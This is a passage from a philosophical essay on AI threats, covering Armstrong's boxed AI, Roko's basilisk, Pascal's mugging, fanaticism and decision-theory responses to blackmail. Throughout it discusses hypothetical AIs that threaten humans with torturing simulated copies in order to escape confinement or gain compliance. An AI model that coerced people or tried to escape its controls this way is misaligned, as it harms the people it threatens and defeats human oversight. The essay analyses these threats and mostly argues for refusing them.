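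Indifference also leads to a paradox if there is no limit to the number of duplicates. In Weatherson's example, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on six. Otherwise he will let him go, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, and tell them the same story. He will then roll again, torture both duplicates if the die lands on six, and otherwise make two duplicates of each, continuing until he tortures someone. Each person who hears the story seems to have a one in six chance of torture. But if the process ends in the second round, Dr. Evil tortures two of the three people who heard it, and if it ends in the third, he tortures four of the seven. Whichever round it ends in, he tortures more than half of them, so Indifference seems to make torture more likely than not.

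Someone who believes in Indifference can escape the contradiction only by giving up the very natural rule that if something is more likely than not in every possible case, it is more likely than not overall. The paradox arises only if the process might never end. Armstrong's AI makes a finite number of copies, so the paradox does not affect its threat directly, but it is a reason to be less confident in the principle behind the threat.

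Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, thinks a person in this position should stay confident of being the original. He accepts that their evidence after the copying may well be neutral. But they were confident beforehand, and they have learned nothing they would earlier have counted as a reason for doubt. Schwarz shows how the doubt could cost them money. Suppose that before the copying, they buy a ticket for 90 cents that is worth a dollar if they once went to school. Afterwards they think they may be a duplicate who never went to school, so they sell the ticket back for 60 cents. They are certain to lose 30 cents, and they could have predicted the loss before buying the ticket.

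The doubt would also make wishful thinking far too easy. Schwarz imagines someone with a lump in their neck that could be cancer. They have a hundred copies of themselves made, all with harmless lumps, and then conclude that they are probably a copy and have nothing to worry about.

These are good reasons for the original to stay confident. But every copy starts with the same confidence, so if the original and a million copies all follow Schwarz's advice, only the original will be right. Schwarz holds that his rules are about how a mind's beliefs should change over time, and are not meant for someone asking what to believe now. Dave is asking that question, however, and he cannot tell whether he existed before the copying.

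### How much doubt is enough

Dr. Evil's reason to surrender does not require a 50% chance that he is Dup. Let *c* be that chance, and suppose he cares only about himself and his plan. He has a chance *c* of being tortured if he refuses, and a chance 1 − *c* of losing his plan if he surrenders, since Dup has no real bomb to give up. Surrendering is therefore better if torture is more than (1 − *c*)/*c* times as bad for him as losing the plan.

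If *c* is 50 per cent, torture only has to be the worse of the two losses. If *c* is 40 per cent, it has to be more than one and a half times as bad as the other loss, and if *c* is 1 per cent, more than 99 times as bad. If someone uses a range of 40 to 60 per cent, as Weatherson allows, the same choice will be better throughout the range unless the two losses are close. A range of 0 to 100 per cent would not settle which choice is better. Someone who follows Schwarz could ignore the threat, but if the torture were bad enough, he would have to be almost certain that he was the original.

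### A million copies of Dave

Armstrong's AI relies on numbers. If it has made N exact copies of Dave, there are N + 1 people who might be the one now reading the screen, and Indifference gives each of them an equal chance. Dave's chance of being a copy is then

N/(N + 1).

With one copy, Dave's chance of being a copy is one half, as it was for Dr. Evil. With a million copies, it is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999 per cent, which leaves him roughly one chance in a million of being the man outside the box.

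This calculation assumes that the copies exist. Dr. Evil could trust the Philosophy Defense Force, but Dave has no such reason to trust an AI that is trying to escape. He may also doubt that it could learn enough about his brain from a typed conversation to copy his mind. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has made the copies. The simplest method is to multiply that by N/(N + 1), his chance of being a copy if they exist. The result stays below 1 per cent however many copies the AI claims to have made. Some philosophers would give extra weight to possible worlds that contain more people in Dave's position, and then a large enough number of copies could outweigh his doubt. Elga's principle applies only within one world, so it does not settle whether they are right.

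Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, all in his state of mind, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. With a hundred such brains, he could be any of 102 individuals, counting Dr. Evil and Dup. He would then have a 98 per cent chance of being tortured if he surrendered and only a 1 per cent chance if he refused. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of "brain race". Dave could attempt something similar. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that Dave promise that any friendly AI he later built would simulate vast numbers of people in his present situation and reward those who refused.

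### All refuse or all comply

A copy of Dave cannot release the AI into the real world, because his order only changes something inside the simulation the AI is running. Another commenter concluded from this that Dave could safely refuse, since his decision has no effect if he is inside the box, and the AI cannot torture him if he is outside. But a copy's decision determines whether the AI tortures that copy.

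Suppose Dave believes that the N copies exist and that the AI will keep its word. He cares a great deal about humanity, so his loss is H = 1,000,000 if it dies out and T = 1,000 if he is tortured. If he treats his own choice as separate from everyone else's, refusing has an expected loss of T × N/(N + 1). Complying has an expected loss of H/(N + 1), because it releases the AI only if he is the original. He should then comply whenever N × T is greater than H, and the AI can make this true by making more copies.

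However, exact copies in the same situation will all reach the same decision, so Dave cannot comply as a copy while the original refuses. If they all refuse, the AI tortures the copies and humanity survives. If they all comply, the AI tortures nobody and humanity is lost. Complying therefore has an expected loss of all of H, whether or not Dave is the original.

| Number of copies | Chance of being a copy | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying, if the choices are separate | Expected loss from complying, if all choose alike |
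|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | About 1,000 | About 1 | 1,000,000 |

With a million copies, complying looks a thousand times better than refusing if their choices are separate, but a thousand times worse if they are linked. If Dave accounts for the link, his expected loss from refusing cannot exceed T, so if he would accept torture to save humanity, extra copies give him no selfish reason to change his mind. Whether the suffering of a million other people should change his mind is a separate moral question.

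A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could accept that all the Daves will choose alike and still use the separate calculation, because one Dave's choice does not cause another's. That calculation would be easier to defend if the copies were only approximate, since a copy might then save himself while the original refused. But the AI needs very close copies, because otherwise Dave could tell that he was not one of them.

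A third commenter reduced the puzzle to whether one is willing to be tortured to save the world from an unfriendly AI. The engineer faces nearly that choice in the open threat, except that the man outside the box will escape the torture. The commenter added that if the copies count morally, they should also get a vote. Since they all choose as Dave does, his refusal is theirs too, and each has decided to take the risk for humanity's sake.

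In another version of the threat, the AI says that if the real person refuses, it will create millions of simulated people, put them through the same conversation, and torture them all whatever they answer. Nobody can protect themselves by giving in, because the real person is never tortured and the simulated people always are. But if the real person and the simulated people choose alike, anyone who refuses can infer that the real person refused too. That means the simulated people exist, and the person refusing is almost certainly one of them. Refusing is therefore strong evidence that one will be tortured, so evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to favour giving in.

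### Whether a reconstructed person would be the same person

If Dave is a copy, he will feel the pain himself, whatever his relation to the man outside, so he does not need a theory of personal identity to be afraid. But someone worried about the threat from the future may die before the AI exists. They have to ask whether a reconstruction made long after their death would be them, and whether they have any selfish reason to care what happens to it.

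The best-known work on this question is the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with that person's memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be the original, yet each has everything the original would have had by surviving alone. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, rather than identity. This continuity can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Schwarz argues similarly that the rules for how a mind should update its beliefs ought to apply after such a division whether or not the original person has survived it.

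On Parfit's view, a perfect copy made at the moment of death could matter to a person almost as much as their own future. A reconstruction from emails, photographs and old forum posts would preserve much less, because the AI would have to invent most of the memories, and many different minds would fit the same records. A person might pity such a reconstruction, and perhaps feel some special concern for it, without having much reason to fear its pain as their own. Other philosophers think a person is a particular living body. On that view, even a perfect reconstruction would be somebody else, though torturing it would still be an atrocity.

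In *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking essay for April Fools' Day, Scott Alexander (2018) suggests that if consciousness is a mathematical object, two copies of the same consciousness may be a single stream of experience running in two places. An AI could then run a million simulations of a person, alter them slightly, and so "capture" nearly all of that person's consciousness. If it did this just as the person died, they would carry on inside the simulation. One reader objected that, by this logic, making a replica of someone on the moon would instantly leave the person on Earth half as conscious, which is very hard to believe.

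Other readers disagreed about what self-interest covers. One, a doctoral student in neuroscience, argued that people care about their future selves because those selves will have their memories and personality, and that a simulation would have them too. Another replied that he cares about his future self because he will one day become him, and finds it much less compelling to care about a version of himself whose experiences he will never have. The second view fits most people's instincts, but it does not settle whether someone would "become" a reconstruction made after their death, which is the point in dispute.

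An anxious person could avoid the question of identity by wondering whether they are already the reconstruction, reliving an earlier life before the punishment begins. They would then be in Dave's position and would feel any torture themselves. But they have even less reason than Dave to believe that such copies exist, because no AI has told them so. Indifference would divide their credence among the original and the copies only if an AI had actually made copies, and it gives them no reason to think that one has.

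## Endless suffering and very small probabilities

Someone can think an AI is very unlikely to torture them forever and still be afraid, because the loss would be so large. The expected loss from refusing a threat is *p*T, where *p* is the chance of torture after a refusal and T is the loss from torture. However small *p* is, a large enough T makes *p*T greater than H, the loss from giving up humanity's future. If T is infinite, any *p* above zero seems to be enough, so the person apparently doesn't need to ask how likely the threat is.

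### How long "endless" could be

Known physics offers no way to keep a mind running forever. A mind needs usable energy, whether it runs on a brain or a computer, and an AI could gather only a finite supply because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated in *Time Without End* (1979) that a mind might make a finite supply last forever by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for longer and longer. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that this fails if the expansion keeps accelerating, because such a universe never cools below a certain temperature and the mind eventually cannot get rid of its waste heat.

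Finite torture could still be extremely long. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) guesses very loosely that the matter within humanity's reach could support the equivalent of 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. An AI that used all of that matter to torture one victim might produce about 10<sup>82</sup> years of torture, while the universe is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old.

The infinite case still matters, though, because physicists may be wrong about the distant future. If someone gives that even one chance in a trillion, their calculation still includes a small probability of infinite torture, which makes the expected suffering infinite.

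### Pascal's wager with the signs reversed

The classic argument of this kind comes from the unfinished notes that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left at his death in 1662. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains, Pascal thought reason could not settle whether God exists, but everyone has to bet on it by how they live. Someone who bets on God and is right gains an infinitely happy eternity. Every other outcome, on the standard reading, has finite value. If *g* is the probability that God exists, betting on God has an expected value of *g* × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite for any ordinary *g* above zero. Betting against God has a finite expected value, so a rational person should bet on God.

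Most critics disputed Pascal's premises. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, granted them all and argued that the conclusion still does not follow. Suppose someone tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinite, so this has the same expected value as betting on God outright. So does betting on God only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who has a beer instead has some chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is also infinite. Every act therefore has the same expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to choose one act over another.

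Suppose the infinite outcome is torture instead of a reward, as it is for the engineer whom an AI has ordered to hand over the key. If complying made her perfectly safe, she would lose only H by doing so. Refusing would have an infinite expected loss, and so would tossing a coin to decide. Hájek's coin toss would therefore not help her, because complying would be the only act with a finite expected loss.

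But complying does not make her perfectly safe. The AI may break its promise, or another AI may torture her later. She may even drop the key down a drain while trying to obey. Her chance of endless torture if she complies, *q*, may be far smaller than *p*, but as long as both are ordinary probabilities above zero, the two expected losses are

refusing: *p* × ∞ = ∞

complying: H + *q* × ∞ = ∞.

She can no longer use the calculation to rank the two acts. If she also thinks there is some chance of endless happiness, the result is undefined, because she has to subtract one infinity from another.

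In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011), the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the wager against the coin-toss objection. If the coin lands tails, the person no longer has an infinite expectation, so the reasoning that made the first toss acceptable applies again. Anyone who keeps tossing will almost certainly end up betting on God. An AI could likewise repeat its demand every morning. But the engineer has no comparable reason to toss again, because all her options, including a flat refusal, have the same infinite expected loss.

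### Infinities that can be compared

This tie should not reassure us much. Most people would rather face a one in a million chance of endless torture than a 99 per cent chance, and a method that ranks the two equally is flawed. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie in Pascal's case by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite reward. For the engineer, this would mean choosing the act with the smaller chance of endless torture.

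Hájek also shows how to reformulate the wager so that it needs no tie-breaker. One method uses the surreal numbers, in which an infinite number such as ω behaves much like an ordinary one, so half of ω is smaller than ω. Another ranks two kinds of value, so that any improvement in the more important kind outweighs every gain in the other. A third takes the average value per year over an infinite future, so no finite period affects the result. These methods give the following results when applied to torture.

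| How to count endless torture | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | When complying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary infinity | ∞ | ∞ | No answer |
| As the surreal number ω | *p*ω | H + *q*ω | When *p* exceeds *q* by more than H/ω |
| As worse than any amount of other loss | *p* of the worse kind | *q* of the worse kind, and H of the other | Whenever *p* exceeds *q* |
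| As an average over infinite time | *p* | *q* | Whenever *p* exceeds *q* |

Hájek rejects these versions as readings of Pascal because they make salvation less than the best possible thing. Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing, but in these versions ω + 1 is bigger than ω, so something could be better than heaven. This objection doesn't help the engineer, because the AI's threat does not have to be the worst thing imaginable. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, defends even Pascal's original argument by comparing ratios of utilities instead of the utilities themselves.

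Hájek's objection therefore defeats the claim that an infinite penalty is enough to decide whether to give in. With a better way of counting, the answer depends on whether *p* is greater than *q*. If it is, the last two methods require the engineer to sacrifice humanity for the slightest reduction in her chance of endless torture. They also require her to sacrifice everything else she cares about for similar reductions in any other risk of it. This is a good reason to doubt that endless torture should outrank every other loss in this way.

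### Many gods and many AIs

An older objection to Pascal bears on whether *p* exceeds *q*. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. If several gods each offer heaven to their own followers, the infinite reward is no help in choosing between them. In 1966 James Cargile pointed out that such gods are easy to invent, since for every number there could be a god who likes contemplating that number best. The most awkward god for Pascal is the "perverse master", who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* takes this example from Michael Martin.

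Pascal's defenders answer that these gods are not equally likely. Jeff Jordan dismisses the more outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue for favoring an absolutely perfect god as the simplest hypothesis, just as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Philosophers still disagree about how strong the objection is. Duncan argues in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that its most ambitious form fails but a more modest version succeeds.

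These replies are much weaker when applied to a future AI. No long tradition describes what such an AI would punish, and simplicity does not clearly favour one that punishes people for failing to help it, since an AI that punishes nobody is simpler.

### Pascal's mugging

Finite threats can cause this kind of trouble too. In *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is vastly larger still.

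The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky worried about how small the chance of the threat being real would have to be to offset the stakes. Under one standard way of assigning probabilities before seeing evidence, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the stranger can increase the stakes much faster than the added complexity reduces the probability.

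The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger promises to return the next day with a reward, and he raises the offer whenever Pascal says he probably won't. Pascal finally accepts a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Yudkowsky thinks this number is too small to make the point, because he would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> to a random stranger's claim to magic powers.

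A future AI would not need magic powers, however, so its threat might be more probable than the stranger's. Suppose that refusing raises a person's chance of torture by one in 10<sup>15</sup>, and that the torture would last 10<sup>20</sup> years. The expected amount of extra torture is

10<sup>−15</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>5</sup> years,

or 100,000 years. Someone who would accept a thousand years of torture to save humanity, but no more, should apparently give in. The probability in this sum is invented, but a different one would not make the problem go away. If the torture could last 10<sup>82</sup> years, one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> would give the same 100,000 years.

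The probability that the AI carries out its threat may fall as the threatened torture gets longer. A liar can threaten a long torture as easily as a short one, so a bigger number is no evidence of a bigger danger. An AI that meant its threat would need more resources for a longer torture and would be less likely to think it worthwhile. If making the torture ten times longer makes it ten times less likely, the expected amount of torture stays the same, but nobody knows whether the probability falls that quickly.

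The calculation is also one-sided, because H can be enormous too. For someone who gives every future life equal weight, the loss of humanity may be comparable to the longest torture physics allows, and that loss would be certain. The mugging is most troubling for people who care mainly about themselves, or when the demand is small.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

One way to resist is to say that utility is bounded, so there is a limit to how bad anything can be. If torture can never be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing humanity, then T is at most 1,000H. A threat that raises the chance of torture by less than one in 1,000 then has an expected loss below H, so it cannot justify giving humanity up, however many years of torture it involves.

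The limit must apply to the total badness of a life of pain. Hájek considers whether a human being could appreciate only a finite amount of an infinite reward. There may similarly be a limit to how much pain a brain can feel at once, but that would not limit how long the pain lasts. A bounded utility function therefore has to give later years of torture less and less weight, even though the victim would feel them just as keenly.

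This implies a choice that few people would make. Let H be 1, and suppose that a million years of torture counts as a loss of 999 and 10<sup>20</sup> years counts as 999.999. A 99.9 per cent chance of 10<sup>20</sup> years then has an expected loss of 0.999 × 999.999, or about 998.999, which is slightly less than the loss of 999 from a million years for certain. Someone with these values should therefore accept torture that is a hundred trillion times longer in exchange for one chance in a thousand of escaping it altogether.

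The ceiling also gives less protection when the demand is small. Roko's AI demanded only donations, whereas the engineer is asked to give up humanity. If the worst possible torture is a billion times as bad as losing a year's savings, a one in a hundred million chance of it is enough to justify paying.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to resist is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, which such men do not usually worry about. Monton defends a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He asks what someone should do if a stranger hands them a baby and says that torturing it will prevent immense suffering in a distant galaxy. The claim is very unlikely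 to be true, but the stranger can always make the number of distant victims larger. Monton thinks it is better to ignore the claim than to calculate the expected suffering.

Buffon's threshold is much too high for ordinary life. As Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, pilots rehearse emergencies they will probably never meet, and buildings may collapse at a rate of only about one in a million a year, or less. The risks are this low because many people took small probabilities seriously. With a threshold of one in a trillion, we would still take engineering risks seriously, but we would also have to take seriously any threat slightly more probable than that.

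Small risks also add up. Suppose someone who follows Buffon accepts a one in 20,000 chance of torture in return for a penny, because they count the chance as zero. If they do this 100,000 times, they are more than 99 per cent likely to be tortured. They could avoid this by considering all the choices together, but then they need a rule for which risks to group. The philosopher Petra Kosonen shows in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that people who ignore small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

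Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would not settle the argument about Roko's basilisk either. LessWrong users' guesses at its probability ranged from about one in ten billion to more than one in a thousand, so if the threshold fell between those numbers, they would still disagree about whether to ignore the basilisk.

### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a large enough stake, however improbable, outweighs any certain loss. The alternatives also have problems, even though fanaticism sounds like a mistake. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out these problems in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), with the example of a dying person to whom the devil offers longer and longer extensions of a happy life, each at slightly worse odds.

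The same argument works with torture. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten years of torture seems worse than one year for certain. A hundred years at 99.9 per cent of that probability seems worse still. After 50,000 such steps, the torture would last 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but its probability would be below one in 10<sup>21</sup>. If every step makes things worse, the last prospect is worse than the first, and a person should accept a year of torture for certain to avoid it.

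One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that at some step, making the torture ten times longer does not outweigh a tiny reduction in its probability. Bounded utility and probability thresholds both imply this. The other way is to deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both of these positions hard to accept, along with the conclusion itself.

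Physical limits shorten the chain, but it can still reach very small probabilities. If torture can last at most 10<sup>82</sup> years, there can be only 82 tenfold increases, and if each one reduces the probability to 99.9 per cent of its previous value, the final probability is still about 92 per cent. But if ten times as much torture is also worse when its probability falls by a third, the probability after 82 steps is about four in 10<sup>15</sup>, which is small enough to make the engineer's problem a real one.

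Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that those who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on unrelated facts, such as how happy people were in the ancient Indus Valley. If value has an upper limit, it matters how much value the world already contains. People who reject fanaticism might even refuse a gamble before learning anything about the Indus Valley, while knowing that they would take it whatever they learned.

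Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of them do support it, and he finds every consistent view in the area very strange. Christian Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025), suggests a compromise in which a person's preferences can be incomplete, so the person need not rank the tiny chance of a vast outcome against the certain one.

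Fanaticism is therefore a serious position, but it does not imply that the engineer should give in. A fanatic cares about every tiny chance of vast suffering, including the chances that compliance creates. If the engineer gives power over the world to an AI that has just threatened her with endless torture, she may well increase the expected amount of torture, including her own. A fanatic might therefore conclude that nothing matters more than keeping such an AI in its box.

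### A penalty for claims of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability and leaving the values unchanged. If a decision affects X people, only a handful of them could be the one who makes it, so a person should start by assuming a roughly one in X chance of being in that position. Multiplying that chance by the X people at stake gives about the same result however large X is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

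Yudkowsky worried that this would make people dismiss even very strong evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (one followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros). He tears open the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still doesn't believe the offer, because no experience a human brain can have would be strong enough evidence to overcome a penalty that large. The victim would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

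Yudkowsky thinks the penalty can be applied more sensibly. If the mugger's evidence is a million times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't, his victim should act as though a million lives were at stake, whatever number he claims. Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind, but he knows of no better proposal. The penalty also still allows people to believe ordinary facts about their own situation. The early humans who could influence 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of future life would start with a probability of about one in 10<sup>68</sup> that they had such influence. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that, and human eyes take in far more every second.

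The penalty depends on the number of people affected. A commenter on LessWrong's *Tactics against antipascal mugging* pointed out that it therefore does not apply if the mugger threatens to make one person suffer with unimaginable intensity. It also does not apply if one person would suffer for an unimaginably long time, which is the usual threat from an AI. Someone could extend the penalty to duration by arguing that a person who will live for 10<sup>20</sup> years would be extremely unlikely to find themselves in the first century of that life. But that reasoning counts just as heavily against a long and happy future, and it could make people ignore good evidence of one.

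### When opposite threats cancel

These responses don't address whether complying would make the person any safer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post argued that the mugger's threat should cancel out, and compared it to the possibility that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP will cause some hidden being to torture billions of people. Nobody worries about that possibility, because there is no reason to think typing the letters is more or less likely to cause the torture than not typing them.

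Another commenter answered that the risk does not cancel, because the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others doubted that this applies to a being with magic powers who has every reason to lie. But the risk cancels completely only if torture is exactly as likely after a refusal as after compliance. Suppose that the chance of 10<sup>20</sup> years of torture is 1.1 in 10<sup>15</sup> after a refusal and 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> after compliance. The difference is only 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>, but it still comes to 10,000 years of expected torture. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to do such sums would let tiny differences like this one dominate everything it did.

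So the response works only where a person has no reason to favour one side. In the open threat, the engineer has such a reason, because the AI has told her what it wants and she can see that it controls the building. Her *p* may be far greater than her *q*, and neither is likely to be tiny, so the puzzles about small probabilities mostly don't apply to her.

In the threat from the future, no AI has communicated a threat. The person has only an argument about what some AI might want, and rival AIs might want the opposite, so the person may be unable to tell whether helping makes torture more or less likely. This uncertainty does not prove that torture is equally likely whether they help or not. But if they do not know which choice makes it more likely, even a large T does not yet give them a reason to choose either one.

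### Does expecting a powerful AI change the answer?

Horosphere, who defended the basilisk in 2026, has argued that it should not be compared with the mugging, because many people expect a superintelligent AI and hardly anyone expects to meet a wizard from outside the universe. Horosphere also thinks the opposite threats are less evenly matched in the basilisk's case. It is easy to imagine a god who punishes believers, but an AI that punishes people for helping to create it would be working against its own existence.

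The first point is true, and it rules out the quickest way of dismissing the basilisk, which is to call the whole scenario too far-fetched to consider. But the chance that a powerful AI will exist is only one part of the calculation. Let *s* be that chance. Let *u* be the chance that, if the AI exists, it tortures a given person who refused to help, and let *v* be the chance that it tortures the same person if they helped. Leaving other sources of torture aside, the difference that matters is

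*p* − *q* = *s*(*u* − *v*).

Raising *s* from 1 per cent to 90 per cent makes this difference 90 times larger without changing its sign. If *u* and *v* are equal, the difference stays at zero. If *v* is greater, a more probable AI gives the person a stronger reason not to help.

Horosphere's second point is an argument that *u* is greater than *v*. The argument would be good if the only alternative to the basilisk were an AI that wished it had never existed itself. But a rival AI that punished people for helping the basilisk could still be glad to exist, and the person deciding today does not know which kind people will build.

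A high value of *s* also does not make *u* large. The AI would still need a reason to prefer real torture to a bluff, and evidence that companies will soon build a superintelligence does not show that it would have one. A person who fears the threat needs evidence about how their choice would change what the AI does to them.

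## Refusal as a policy: what the decision theories advise

In the open threat, the engineer may have evidence of this kind. Suppose the AI has convinced her that it will torture her if she refuses and leave her alone if she hands over the key. She cares about humanity but would find endless torture even worse than human extinction, so T is greater than H. She will lose T if she refuses and H if she complies.

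Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should comply, because handing over the key causes the smaller loss. She should also comply under evidential decision theory (EDT), because learning that she had complied would be better news than learning that she had refused. The two theories differ on Newcomb's problem, but they agree here because the threat has already arrived and she knows what will follow from each answer.

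The AI may be able to work this out too. If it threatens only people it expects to give in, it picked her because it expected her to reason this way, and it might have left a reliable refuser alone. Functional decision theory (FDT) accounts for this by having her choose as if her choice also determined what the AI predicted.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect. Followers of causal or evidential decision theory would pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so she blackmails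 them. A follower of functional decision theory would refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter, so the blackmailer does not send one.

Followers of CDT and EDT can foresee this problem. Before the blackmailer has made her prediction, they would gladly buy a device that made them unable to pay. But CDT recommends such a device only if it can still affect the prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a wealthy computer program that follows CDT and can rewrite itself to refuse blackmail. A researcher who might blackmail it will base his prediction on a copy of its original code. Because rewriting itself now cannot change that copy, the program leaves itself open to blackmail. An AI might similarly predict the engineer's response from emails she wrote years before she resolved to refuse.

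EDT has a further weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein show with a letter that threatens nothing. An investor thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the investor would pay $100 million on receiving his letter. He sends it only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will not. Paying cannot prevent the scandal, but once the letter has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there isn't one, so EDT recommends it. An investor who pays loses an average of

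0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million,

while one who refuses loses an average of $0.6 million. An AI could send a similar letter about torture it had already decided on, and a follower of EDT would give in to it.

| | Before the AI makes its prediction | Once the threat arrives | On receiving the letter about the scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Bind yourself to refuse, if you can | Give in, unless you are bound | Refuse |
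| EDT | Bind yourself to refuse, if you can | Give in, unless you are bound | Pay |
| FDT | Plan to refuse, if the AI predicts well enough | Refuse, on the same condition | Refuse |

### How well the AI would have to predict

No real predictor is perfect, so someone with a policy of refusing may still receive a threat by mistake. A simple model shows how much this matters, though its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* about whether a person would give in. It threatens only those it expects to give in, tortures everyone who refuses, and spares everyone who complies.

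A person who would refuse receives a threat only if the AI misjudges them, so a policy of refusing costs (1 − *a*)T on average. A person who would give in receives a threat whenever the AI judges them correctly, so a policy of giving in costs *a*H. Refusing is the better policy when (1 − *a*)T is less than *a*H, or

*a* > T/(T + H).

If torture is 1,000 times as bad for her as human extinction, the AI has to be right more than 1,000 times in 1,001, or about 99.9 per cent of the time.

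| Accuracy of the AI | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of giving in | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100H | 0.9H | Giving in |
| 99% | 10H | 0.99H | Giving in |
| 99.99% | 0.1H | 0.9999H | Refusing |

Refusing an AI that is right 99 times in 100 is about ten times as bad as giving in, so FDT does not recommend refusing every threat.

The mistake that matters most is taking a refuser for someone who would give in. Yudkowsky and Soares consider only this mistake and assume that people who would pay always receive the letter. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of refusers, refusing costs an average of $900, which is less than the $1,000 she demands, so FDT recommends refusing. If the figure is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. (They print 0.011 per cent for the second case, but this must be a slip, because the average cost would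 then be only $110.)

Doubt about the AI's promise to spare people who comply makes refusing more attractive. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it tortures them anyway, each person who gives in loses H + 0.01T on average, or 11H. The accuracy the AI needs for refusing to be the better policy then falls to 1,000 in 1,011, or about 98.9 per cent, so refusing becomes better against an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time.

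Some AIs might threaten everyone, regardless of how they expect people to respond. Suppose that one in a hundred does this, and that the others predict with 99.99 per cent accuracy and keep their promises. The expected loss is then about 10H under a policy of refusing and still about H under a policy of giving in. In this model, refusing is better only if fewer than about one AI in 1,100 threatens everyone.

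If T is infinite, (1 − *a*)T is infinite for any accuracy below 100 per cent, while *a*H remains finite, so refusing comes out worse than giving in. This assumes that giving in carries no risk of endless torture, because any such risk would make both quantities infinite.

### Predictions that ignore her reasoning

An AI can also predict people accurately without modelling how they think. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation, so it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

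The AI might likewise expect the engineer to give in because almost everyone gives in to torture, and it could be right 99.99 per cent of the time without knowing anything about her. But its prediction would then depend on what other people had done, so her decision would not be linked to it unless they had reasoned much as she does. Without that link, FDT would advise her to give in, even though the AI's accuracy is above the threshold. The formula gives FDT's advice only when the AI's predictions depend on the reasoning of the people it might threaten.

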